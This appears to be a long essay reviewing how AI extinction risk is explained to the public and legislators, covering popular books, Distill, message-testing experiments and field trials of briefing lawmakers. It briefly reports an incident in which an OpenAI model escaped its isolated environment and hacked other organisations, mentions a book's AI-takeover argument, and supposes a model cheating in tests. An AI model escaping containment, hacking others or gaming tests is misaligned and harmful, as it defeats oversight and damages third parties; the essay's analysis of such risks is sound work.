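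A forecaster can set a story in 2027 and still think the event will probably happen later. Suppose they give 2027 a 20% chance, give the next two years 15% each and spread the other 50% over later decades. The most likely single year is 2027, so the story has to be set then, yet there is an 80% chance that the event happens later. This is difficult to convey in a story, which gives events dates but not probabilities. On Bright Bulb, a small podcast, a presenter said that the timeline "isn't some distant sci-fi future, it's 2027". The video's narrator leaves out "We predict that", the first words of the scenario's opening claim, and the transcription software turned "chain of thought reasoning" into "chain of bot reasoning".

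### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it became a bestseller. They are specialists who wrote for the public directly, without a popularizer such as Tim Urban who might mislabel their ideas. But the title leaves out a condition. They claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and today's understanding of AI. The condition matters for policy because it implies that better understanding might make the technology safe. They want an international agreement to halt its development in the meantime.

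Readers seem to have grasped at least one of the main arguments. Under a review of the book on Astral Codex Ten, someone had apparently suggested that a superintelligent AI would know what its makers wanted. Another reader replied that it would know but probably wouldn't care. He explained that evolution shaped people to leave many descendants, and most people who know this still don't try to. This is a simplification, but in two sentences it supplies the missing step, which is that an AI could know a goal without sharing it. Readers in the same discussion were already arguing about whether a treaty could work.

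Reviewers were divided. New Scientist's reviewer rejected the book's conclusion, while Alexander, who shares much of the authors' concern, found their fictional account of an AI takeover needlessly dramatic. Several former US officials endorsed the book before publication, including Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Defense Department's AI centre. He wrote that he was sceptical that AI was on course to cause extinction, but that the authors' proposed safeguards deserved serious consideration. His endorsement shows that the argument reached someone who had run a government programme, and that he understood it without being persuaded. It does not show any effect on policy, since he had already left office and publishers ask for endorsements to sell books.

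A book like this has a different weakness from Urban's essay, because it can report its authors' views perfectly and still mislead readers about the field. Most of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey that Field cites put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% or lower. A legislator who read only Yudkowsky and Soares would understand one argument well but have little idea how many experts reject it.

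### Distill, a journal of explanation

*Distill* was a free online journal created to explain AI research much more carefully, mostly to other specialists. Announcing it, Nielsen (2017) said its articles would let readers work directly with machine-learning models instead of looking at fixed diagrams. Olah and Carter's essay on research debt appeared there. After a little over a year, the editors reported that the journal had had more than a million readers and that its papers had been cited 23 times each on average (Distill, 2018). They also reported that some articles linked to working code, but only about 3% of those articles' readers had opened it.

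The journal stopped publishing in July 2021. Its editors were all volunteers and had spent more than 50 hours improving some of the early articles. They wrote in Distill (2021) that several of them had burned out. Their roles also conflicted, because an editor might coach an author for weeks and then have to decide whether to reject the article. Few people could write such articles, and some of those who could were editors, so critics accused the journal of promoting its own staff. The editors held back several of their own articles in response.

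Distill's editors had also stopped believing that a journal would win academic credit for explanation and so lead more researchers to do it. They thought open-minded institutions already valued good explanations wherever they appeared, while conservative ones ignored Distill. In their view, too few people had both scientific and design skills and the time to use them. They recommended that authors publish on their own websites, much as Urban had always done. But their evidence comes from one journal for specialists, and they did not test whether paid editors would have lasted longer.

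### What popular writers offer, and what they lose

Urban got the central argument right and reached people who would never open a journal. He started from his readers' doubts, such as whether we could just switch the machine off and why it would want anything. He also had no employer with an interest in AI. Kokotajlo gave up a job at OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he believed this could cost him his shares. A company's representative in front of a committee, by contrast, speaks for an employer with an interest in AI. But writers who are independent of AI companies still depend on others. MIRI relies on donations, Urban needs readers, and some funders now pay for videos and journalism about AI risk.

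Popular writers have good reasons to prefer a vivid story, and laboratory studies of messages passed from person to person also suggest that caveats are easily dropped. Urban's account of the survey shows that the loss can be subtle. Urban kept the percentages, and most of the distortion came from three adjectives, a guessed number and a combined sample. A reader who checked the dates against the paper would have found them all correct.

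Bloggers are not required to correct their mistakes. Distill asked readers to report errors through a public page, where others could see the complaint and the response. Urban made some changes to his essay, but readers cannot tell which sentences are new, and most will never visit the separate website that has Muehlhauser's list of errors. A specialist would probably do more good by checking a popular essay before publication than by writing a longer list afterwards.

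The best-documented readers of these texts are technology executives and one vice president, who already had a strong interest in AI or a large staff to follow up. We can learn little from them about whether a state legislator with no staff would read 23,532 words by Urban, or what she would do next.

### Did the warnings recruit builders?

A more serious charge against the popularisers is that they drew people into building the technology. According to *Positive visions for AI*, by Rudolf and Florence, the movement started on a mailing list where Yudkowsky and others discussed an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, and hoped to bring one about. Yudkowsky later became the best-known opponent of building superintelligence.

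Sam Altman has given the most direct evidence for the charge. In February 2015 he recommended *Superintelligence* on his blog, in a post that described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That December he, Musk and others founded OpenAI. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing an opponent and had an interest in presenting his company as a response to the danger, but he was also describing a decision he had helped make.

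It is harder to show that the warnings made AI arrive sooner. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, before Bostrom's book or Urban's essay appeared, so neither text can have helped to fund it. University researchers had shown in 2012 that large neural networks could recognise objects in pictures far better than older methods, and the commercial value of that result would have attracted investors anyway. But OpenAI later released ChatGPT, which set off much of the competition that followed, so if the company would not have existed without these writers, their effect could have been large.

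The same texts also recruited people to work on safety, as Muehlhauser tried to do with his job advertisement. But Urban spent much of his essay describing what superintelligence might do for people, from ending hunger to reversing old age, and a talented reader could have finished it wanting to build superintelligence as soon as possible.

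## Experiments on explaining AI risk to the public

People choose which books and essays to read, so a reader of *Superintelligence* who worries about AI may have worried before opening it. Researchers can separate the effect of a text from the interests of its readers by deciding at random who reads it. If the groups that do and don't read it are large, a difference in their later answers is probably due to the text. Some of the best-known tests of messages about AI risk did not use random assignment. Nearly all of them measured how worried people were, or which message they preferred, rather than what they understood.

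### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, notes that the Washington Post made a similar argument a week later. Experiments can test part of this complaint, which is whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about biased decisions, false information and lost jobs.

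Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and the rest in Britain, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate risks, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same for every topic.

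Participants in the first study then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the second study instead rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be, and those in the third rated all three. The table shows how far the existential-risk headlines shifted each rating. The last column gives the probability of a shift at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 0.05.

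| Rating | Study and scale | Shift in points | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
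| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The only evidence that they also made present harms seem less important is a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third study did not find this fall. Based on its results, the true effect was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely but a small one is possible.

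People in the third study thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if they understood that existential harm could mean the end of humanity. A question testing their understanding might have explained this.

The critics' complaint is also about attention, which is limited. A participant can rate every harm a nine, but a committee that spends its only AI hearing on extinction has no time left for bias. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the harms and to say whether they supported a petition and various AI policies, but their article concentrates on the ratings. It is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make the public much less worried about present harms, but it doesn't show how editors and legislators spend their time.

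### Jobs and children compared with extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work for the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations, want public pressure for AI regulation, including regulation of the gravest risks. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), they argue that campaigners should talk to the public about concrete harms rather than catastrophe.

Their main evidence is a test of 18 messages on 1,063 people in the United States in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages picked at random and chose the most and least compelling. On average, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Even among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk came only fourth.

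This method ranks messages against each other but doesn't measure whether any of them changed anyone's mind, because there was no comparison group that saw no messages. The ranking therefore can't show whether any message, top or bottom, would persuade people to act, for example by writing to their representative. In the team's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the subject with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

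Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say about a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average was about zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. The result for existential risk likewise depends on how well its three messages were written.

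Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the low score: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to messages about AI. The first explanation fits their results poorly, since messages about weapons of mass destruction are also about death but did moderately well.

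The low priority voters give AI risk may be a bigger obstacle for campaigners than disbelief. In a poll of 3,008 registered US voters, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Either many people can believe this without making it a priority, or some of the 27% did not mean it very seriously. Either way, repeating the claim to them would probably do little.

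Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about present harms will produce laws that also cover catastrophes, such as compulsory testing before release and independent audits. They admit that lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots. Even if the plan changed policy, the voters who supported it would have learned nothing from it about why some researchers fear loss of control.

### Warnings from experts, and an incident

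Campaigners often point out that the people who build AI are worried about it. The consultancy Engagious tested this argument in July 2026 on focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each sentence. The script argued for regulation and cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

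For a second round in August, Engagious replaced the three executives with a real event. An OpenAI model had escaped its isolated environment and hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of this, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect", but gives neither scores nor the number of participants. It also changed other parts of the script, for example by dropping the claim that AI makes people dumber and conceding that the risks sound like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped, as could a different set of participants.

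In the first round, participants supported six proposed measures, including government testing and compulsory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. This finding may matter more for policy, because campaigners may not need to frighten people to win support for those measures.

The argument from expert opinion was the least effective of eleven at raising estimates of AI risk in another informal test, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Members of the public estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, then read one of the arguments and estimated it again. In the main poll, of about 500 people, 65% gave the same answer both times, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

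People who read that argument learned that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on extinction. But before reading anything, respondents gave a median estimate of 11% and an average of 24%. As a reader suggested in a comment on the results, someone who starts at 11% and learns that experts say 5% has good reason to lower their estimate. If so, the argument may have informed people well even though it didn't persuade them.

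Only about 45 people saw each argument, so the ranking is shaky. A dummy argument, which said just that AI might contribute a lot to music production, came third from the bottom at raising estimates but third from the top for being "compelling". The ranking of jobs above extinction also relied on asking people what they found compelling, so it may be misleading.

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) found in two experiments that telling people about a scientific consensus increased their support for uses of AI that benefit society. Experts have no such consensus on catastrophic risk, so the same kind of message can't accurately be used there.

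Field's small experiment on AI researchers found no clear effect from very different kinds of warning. One was a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. Another was a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The groups were too small to show which of these two works better.

### An hour at Harvard

The largest shifts in opinion came from the longest explanation. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes, spent about 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's views before and after.

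Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or something similarly severe, assuming companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) did not change their estimate, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate, none lowered it, and the average rose by 12 percentage points. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it.

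There was no control group, and Soares had an interest in the result both as the speaker and as a co-author of the book. People who attend a talk with that title are also unusual, and 93% of this audience agreed beforehand that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. They answered the second survey minutes after listening to Soares, and some may have felt obliged to show that he had made an impression.

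The survey also asked people how confident they were in their estimates. Confidence rose most among those who had known little, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares interpret this as greater clarity. But on a similar question in 2023, which did not include the assumption about companies, the median AI researcher gave 5%. The newcomers' estimates began far above that figure and rose further. Their views improved if Soares is right about the danger, but if the typical researcher is right, an hour's explanation made them more wrong and more certain. The survey did not ask whether they could repeat any of Kestin's counterarguments, which would have been a better sign of what they had learned.

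### What happens when people pass a message on

Most people will not hear Soares or read a scientific paper, but may hear about the risk from someone who has. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier studied this kind of retelling in the laboratory in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015). The first person in each chain learned about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety is disputed, and told a second person, who told a third, and so on. The message gradually lost its content along the chain, but judgements of the risk spread and grew stronger because people influenced one another.

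People tend to pass on information that fits their first impression and leave out the rest, according to *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, a later paper on the same effect. A group can therefore end up more alarmed than it began, even if the original information was reassuring. In computer simulations of the process by Moussaïd and colleagues, small biases tended to become more extreme even when the message contradicted them.

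Suppose someone learns that a model cheated in one laboratory's tests, but that the testers doubted it was dangerous. After a few retellings, a worried group might remember only that AI cheats, and a sceptical group only that the testers were not concerned, without anyone inventing anything. The chain experiments are about a household chemical, so the strength of the effect for AI is a guess. Writing also differs from conversation in that it can be copied exactly. Tim Urban's readers could do this with his figures, and some copied his misleading labels too.

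### Chatbots as translators

A reader who finds a paper too difficult can now ask a chatbot to summarise it, which removes several people between researcher and reader but adds a new source of error. Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), compared such summaries with the original texts and with summaries by people, looking for conclusions broader than the research supported. For example, "the treatment helped most of the 200 patients in the trial" might become "the treatment helps patients".

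The chatbots overgeneralised much more often than people did, with an odds ratio of 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Both the abstract and the press summary, Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings*, describe the chatbots as nearly five times more likely to overgeneralise, which is slightly too strong. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of human summaries overgeneralised, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives the chatbots odds of about 1.21, or a probability of 55%, which is less than three times the human rate. "Nearly five times" would be right only if people very rarely overgeneralised.

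The analysis covered 4,900 chatbot summaries. Asking the chatbot to be accurate made overgeneralising more common, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse* points out that the researchers tried only a few prompts, worked mostly with medical papers, and used human summaries written by experts. The gap between human and chatbot summaries might have been smaller if hurried journalists had written the human ones. Developers have since replaced the models, so applying the ratio to today's chatbots would require a new test.

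The error is a problem for AI safety because many findings in the field concern one model in one set-up. A legislative aide who asks for a three-sentence summary of such a finding may get a claim about AI models in general. The aide asked for a summary to avoid reading the paper, but would have to open it to notice the error.

### Plain alarm or careful qualification

Some people who want AI risk to be more widely known think advocates qualify their claims too much. They say advocates should begin with one shocking sentence and leave the caveats until the public is paying attention, because they think most people come away from a long, balanced argument knowing only that the subject is complicated.

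In the first round of AI Impacts' polling, each argument for AI risk appeared with counterarguments listed underneath. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate of the risk, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose slightly overall. One-sided coverage had a strong effect in *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation*, an experiment on AI health advice with about 490 people. Those who saw coverage emphasising risks thought the advice riskier than those who saw coverage emphasising benefits. The choice of coverage accounted for about a fifth of the variation in perceived risk that the experiment's other factors left unexplained.

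Other results suggest that qualification helps, or at least does little harm. The Harvard audience listened to counterarguments for much of an hour, with the speaker there to answer them, and its estimates still went up. Engagious had more success after it acknowledged in its script that the risks sounded like a film plot. Blunt messages about extinction came last in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues. A counterargument with a reply may work quite differently from an unanswered one, but none of these tests compared the two directly.

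Better experiments would not end the dispute, because advocates and translators want different things. If true counterarguments lower people's estimates, part of an unqualified message's effect comes from leaving them out. An advocate may accept that for a good cause, but a translator cannot, because the disagreement among researchers is part of what the audience is supposed to learn. The advocate also risks losing the trust of people who hear the counterarguments later. None of these tests followed participants long enough to show whether that happens.

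Without a follow-up, results measured within minutes can't show whether an effect lasts. Alan Gerber and colleagues reported in 2011 that television advertisements in a race for governor of Texas moved voters strongly, but that most of the effect had gone within about a week. Effects on opinions about AI may fade as quickly. Paid online volunteers also read material they might have scrolled past at home. Legislators, whom other researchers have tested separately, may respond differently from both the volunteers and people reading at home.

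### Testing understanding

Average worry is a poor measure of whether an explanation worked. Suppose one reader thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 60% and another thinks it is 1%. After reading a good account of what researchers believe and why they disagree, both put it at 15%. The average has fallen from 30.5% to 15%, so a campaigner would call the text a failure, even though both readers may now understand the subject better.

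To test translation, experimenters would ask people who had read an explanation, and a control group, questions that have right answers, then ask them again a month later. The questions could include whether most researchers in a given survey think extinction is likely, and what the strongest objection is to the argument in the explanation.

*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026) is a registered plan for an experiment on AI and jobs in which 1,500 people each watch one of three short videos. One explains how technology can replace workers, another explains how it can make them more productive, and the third, for the control group, covers an unrelated idea in economics. Participants then take a comprehension check, and the researchers record their expectations, their policy views and whether they sign up to improve their skills. The trial registry entry, dated June 2026,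 gives only the design.

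## Experiments on informing lawmakers

Unlike online volunteers, legislators have aides who read for them, lobbyists who visit them and votes to cast. A few research teams have run field experiments on legislators and mayors, randomly choosing which officials received information in the course of their normal work. One experiment was about AI. The others covered subjects such as child welfare and local taxes, but they tested more demanding kinds of contact and measured more important results than clicks on a link.

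### One email about AI

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, report an experiment on nearly all US state legislative offices, more than 7,300 in total. In late 2021, working with an AI think tank, they sent each office one of six emails at random, inviting it to a webinar on AI for state legislators. Some emails told a story, such as the arrest of Robert Williams, whom a facial-recognition system had wrongly identified. Others gave expert information and linked to a fact sheet. The control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. The emails also stressed either ethics or economic and international competition.

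An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails, and stories raised it by 34%. In a later article for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff put the increase for stories at 30%. They regard stories as about as effective as expert information.

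The percentages are hard to interpret because neither the abstract nor the later article gives the control group's rate. If the groups were equal in size, about 2,400 offices received each kind of message. An increase of 34% would then mean about 40 more offices if 5% of the control offices engaged, but only about eight if 1% did. Response rates to unsolicited email can be as low as the roughly 2% that Jacobson and colleagues got for their survey, though a survey takes more effort than a click.

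The experiment measured interest, not persuasion, although the LSE article describes stories as at least as "persuasive" as expert information. An aide who clicks on a fact sheet may close it after ten seconds, or read it and misunderstand it. The control email linked to information about a think tank, so some of the increase may show only that people would rather read about AI or a wrongful arrest.

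Emails about ethics engaged legislators as much as emails about competition, regardless of party. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more, which suggests that newcomers want information. Offices in better-resourced legislatures also engaged more, so email tends to miss the part-time legislators who have the least help. The experiment took place about a year before ChatGPT came out, and an email about AI probably competes with more messages in a legislator's inbox now.

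### Seventy-five emails about the pandemic

Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, tested a much longer campaign, usually known as SCOPE. They divided the US state and territorial legislators who sat on health committees into a group of 3,034 to be sent emails and a control group of 1,016. From spring 2020 to March 2021, legislators in the first group and their staff received up to 75 emails each. Every email came from a named researcher, who offered to answer questions, and linked to a one- or two-page fact sheet on a problem such as drug overdoses or mask-wearing in the pandemic. The team chose topics that legislative staff were already asking about.

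Scott and colleagues used software to search legislators' social media posts about COVID-19 for roughly 200 phrases that suggest research, such as "data shows" and "evidence-based". Over 16 months, legislators in the control group averaged 1.36 such posts and those who got the emails averaged 1.59. After allowing for the 70% who wrote none, the researchers estimate that the emails increased the number of such posts by 24%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 48%. They estimate a total of 789 extra posts, about one for every four legislators. At 75 emails per legislator, that is about one extra post for every 290 emails, though an email costs very little to send.

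The team did not check the posts for accuracy, so some of the extra posts may have been wrong. A legislator who wrote that "data shows" masks are useless would have counted as using research.

The emails also seem to have made legislators less likely to post about producing new research. Their rate of such posts was 0.31 times the control group's, a 69% reduction, although the abstract reports a 31% reduction. Both groups averaged fewer than one such post per ten legislators, so the estimate is rough. Scott and colleagues suggest that the steady supply of findings may have made legislators feel that enough research already existed. An AI campaign with this effect would mislead its readers, because many basic questions about AI are still open.

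### Fifteen minutes with a legislator

Adam Zelizer, then a doctoral student, worked as an unpaid intern for a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) reports what happened when he briefed members of a state legislature on real bills. He describes the work more informally in the Niskanen Center podcast *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022).

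In 2015 Zelizer prepared briefings on 16 bills and met about 75 legislators. For each legislator he picked four of the bills at random and offered a one-page research report and about 15 minutes of discussion. He then looked at which bills each legislator cosponsored, or publicly signed on to support. This let him compare the same legislator's support for bills chosen for a briefing and bills that were not.

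One bill concerned a scholarship that stopped paying after a student had taken a certain number of courses. Students training to be military officers have to take extra courses, so their funding ran out a semester or two before they graduated. The bill would have exempted those courses from the limit. Few legislators would object to the idea, but a busy one could easily miss the problem without an explanation.

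The briefings increased cosponsorship by 60% over the usual rate. Zelizer says on the podcast that he won about one new cosponsor for every 20 legislators he talked to. If that means 20 briefings on a bill, the effect would be five percentage points. Given the 60% increase, about 8% of legislators would have cosponsored a bill without a briefing and 13% with one.

Most of the briefings presented the bill favorably, so the average effect doesn't show whether legislators understood the bills better or simply noticed them and liked what they heard. But Zelizer's briefing on one bill pointed out a drafting flaw, and legislators who heard it became less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it. This is only one bill, but it is the best sign in any of these trials that legislators responded to a briefing's content and not just to the attention.

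Zelizer also found that informing legislators had a drawback, because it divided them further. Those already inclined to support a bill became more likely to support it, while those inclined against it did not change their minds.

Zelizer's second experiment, in 2016, relied on legislators in this state sharing offices in pairs. For every five legislators whom a briefing persuaded directly, about three more followed because their office-mate had heard it. Zelizer warns that this might not happen on prominent or disputed subjects, where legislators already have more information. On the same podcast, the political scientist Christian Fong describes a similar pattern in Congress. When a member joined a committee mid-session, colleagues who had often cosponsored that member's bills voted with them about four more times per session. The committee seats were not assigned at random, but Fong's result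 suggests that a briefer who can reach only a few people should start with members whom others already consult.

### From an invitation to a policy in Brazil

Zelizer measured support for a bill, which may never become law. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment that tracked whether information led to the adoption of a policy.

The researchers recruited through a convention that Brazil's confederation of municipalities holds for newly elected and re-elected mayors. The late 2016 convention drew 1,818 mayors of towns with 5,000 to 100,000 people. The researchers randomly chose 881 of them for an extra session on raising local tax revenue and invited them by email and text message. The other 937, the control group, could attend everything else at the convention.

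The session lasted 45 minutes. A local instructor explained what an impact evaluation is, then showed the mayors a sample letter that reminds people to pay their taxes. She summarised studies in which such letters had increased payment, answered questions and handed out a printed summary. She used no jargon or statistical tables.

Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended the session. Others met colleagues, went to other sessions or never received the message. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers telephoned the mayors and their tax officials without knowing which group each mayor had been in. They reached someone in 81% of the towns and asked whether the town sent reminders.

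Comparing mayors who attended with mayors who stayed away would have been misleading, because those who attended were younger and more likely to have been to university, and might have adopted the letters anyway. The researchers therefore compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, and then scaled up the difference:

effect of attending = (difference in the share of towns using letters) ÷ (difference in the share of mayors attending)

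Attending the session raised the share of towns using reminder letters by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, compared with a baseline of 31.7% in control towns. Since the invitation raised attendance by about 37 points, it must have raised the use of letters by only about four points across all invited towns. The estimate assumes that an invitation could affect a town only through the session. This is nearly true, although the researchers later emailed the printed summary to invited mayors who had not come, and a few opened it.

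Hjort and colleagues report the ten-point effect as a firm result, but the standard error was 5.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 21. The evidence that people learned something is stronger. Interviewers asked mayors and officials how much reminders would increase tax payment, and compared their answers with the 12% figure the instructor had given. Answers in the control group were off by about 7 points on average, and attending the session cut that error by about 1.4 points, or a fifth. Both the mayors' and the tax officials' answers improved. The tax officials had not been at the convention, so the information must have spread within the town hall.

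The researchers could mark answers to this question, and they asked it more than a year after the session, so it comes closer to testing understanding than anything in the trials on US legislators. But they acknowledge that recommending the letters without any evidence might have worked as well. They also chose a policy that was cheap, easy and uncontroversial.

### How officials weigh a study

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues tested how 764 Brazilian mayors and other municipal officials used research on early childhood programmes. The officials guessed how much a programme would improve children's test scores in their own town. The researchers then offered them the result of a real trial and asked them to guess again. Most officials were willing to give up lottery tickets they had received in the experiment to see the result.

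On average, officials moved their estimates about a third of the way toward the study's result. For example, an official who expected an improvement of 0.5 standard deviations and learned that the study had found 0.2 would end up at about 0.4. Officials did not favour news that confirmed what they already believed. But individual responses varied widely, and 28% of officials did not change their estimate at all while 15% moved it away from the study's result. Some of this is due to rounding, because officials could answer only in steps of 0.1.

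The officials gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, but the difference was too small. Under standard assumptions, the weight a person gives a study, relative to the weight they give their earlier belief, should rise in proportion to the number of people in the study. A Colombian trial was 10.9 times as large as a Jamaican one, but the officials' relative weight on it was only 1.8 times as high. They either trusted the small study too much or the large one too little.

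Lawmakers may well do the same with AI. A result from one model on a handful of tasks can be as vivid as one from many models on thousands, so a legislator may not discount the smaller study enough if a briefer mentions the number of models and tasks only in passing.

### A service that Congress can call on

In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) tested the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a service that begins by asking congressional offices what they want to know. In all the contact described so far, researchers had decided in advance what to tell officials. Here, a trained staff member first meets congressional aides and asks about their plans. The service then matches the office with researchers who know the subject, trains them to work with legislators, and arranges meetings. The researchers may write a short summary, comment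 on the wording of a bill or prepare testimony, but they may not lobby.

An earlier pilot suggests that offices want such help. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that ten congressional offices made 79 requests for evidence. *Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy* adds that the pilot lasted 230 days and that the most common requests were for reviews of ways to prevent a problem (37%) and summaries of its causes (23%).

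The full trial, in 2019, covered policy on children and families. It randomly assigned 96 congressional offices to the service or to a control group that received publicly available research material. In the six months after the service began, the offices introduced 405 bills on that subject, and Crowley and colleagues found research language in 108 of them. They report that 23.3% more offices in the service group than in the control group introduced at least one bill with research language. The two groups were about equally likely to introduce a child and family bill of any kind.

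The effect depends on a small number of offices. The paper's percentages fit a total of 92 offices, 60 of which introduced a bill with research language. If the groups were the same size and "23.3% more" means a ratio, about 33 offices with the service introduced one, compared with 27 without it, a difference of about six. If it means percentage points, the figures are about 35 and 25, a difference of about ten.

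A bill counted if it cited research findings or called for a new study. Neither shows that research changed what the bill would do, or that anyone had understood the research. Aides in the treated offices rated research as 7% more valuable for understanding issues, but no more valuable for deciding what a policy should contain or for defending one.

Crowley and Scott write in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Issues in Science and Technology) that federal bills on behavioural health that cited scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to become law as those that did not. The citations may not be the cause, because a legislator who puts more work into a bill will probably both look for evidence and find more allies.

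Crowley and colleagues also randomly assigned 226 researchers to either the service or ordinary training materials. Contact with policymakers fell among researchers who got only the materials but held steady among those in the service. A service that connects researchers with policymakers may keep them involved when training alone would not.

### Email, meetings and longer contact

| Officials and subject | Contact | Outcome | Reported effect |
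|---|---|---|---|
| US state legislators, AI | One email | Clicks, or joining a webinar | 28% more with expert information, 34% more with stories |
| US state legislators, the pandemic | Up to 75 emails in about a year | Posts that contain research language | 24% more |
| Members of one US state legislature, veterans' bills | A short meeting | Cosponsorship | 60% more |
| Brazilian mayors, tax reminders | A 45-minute session | Use of reminders 15 to 24 months later | 10 points more, or about a third |
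| US congressional offices, children and families | Meetings with matched researchers | Offices that introduced a bill with research language | 23% more |

These percentages don't show which methods work best. A third more clicks is a much smaller achievement than a third more towns with a new policy, and no team compared emails with meetings using the same officials and the same outcome. The congressional trial comes closest to such a comparison, because its control group also received research material. Its result suggests that personal contact adds something beyond what documents achieve alone. Scott and colleagues could not test this, since their control group got no emails.

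Emailing thousands of offices costs little more than emailing hundreds, but few recipients will reply. Scott and colleagues say that each mailing led to two substantial exchanges on average, such as a request for a meeting, or about 150 exchanges from 75 mailings to more than 3,000 offices. Zelizer had 75 conversations in one building and could notice when a legislator had misunderstood him. Email may work best for finding the offices that want to talk.

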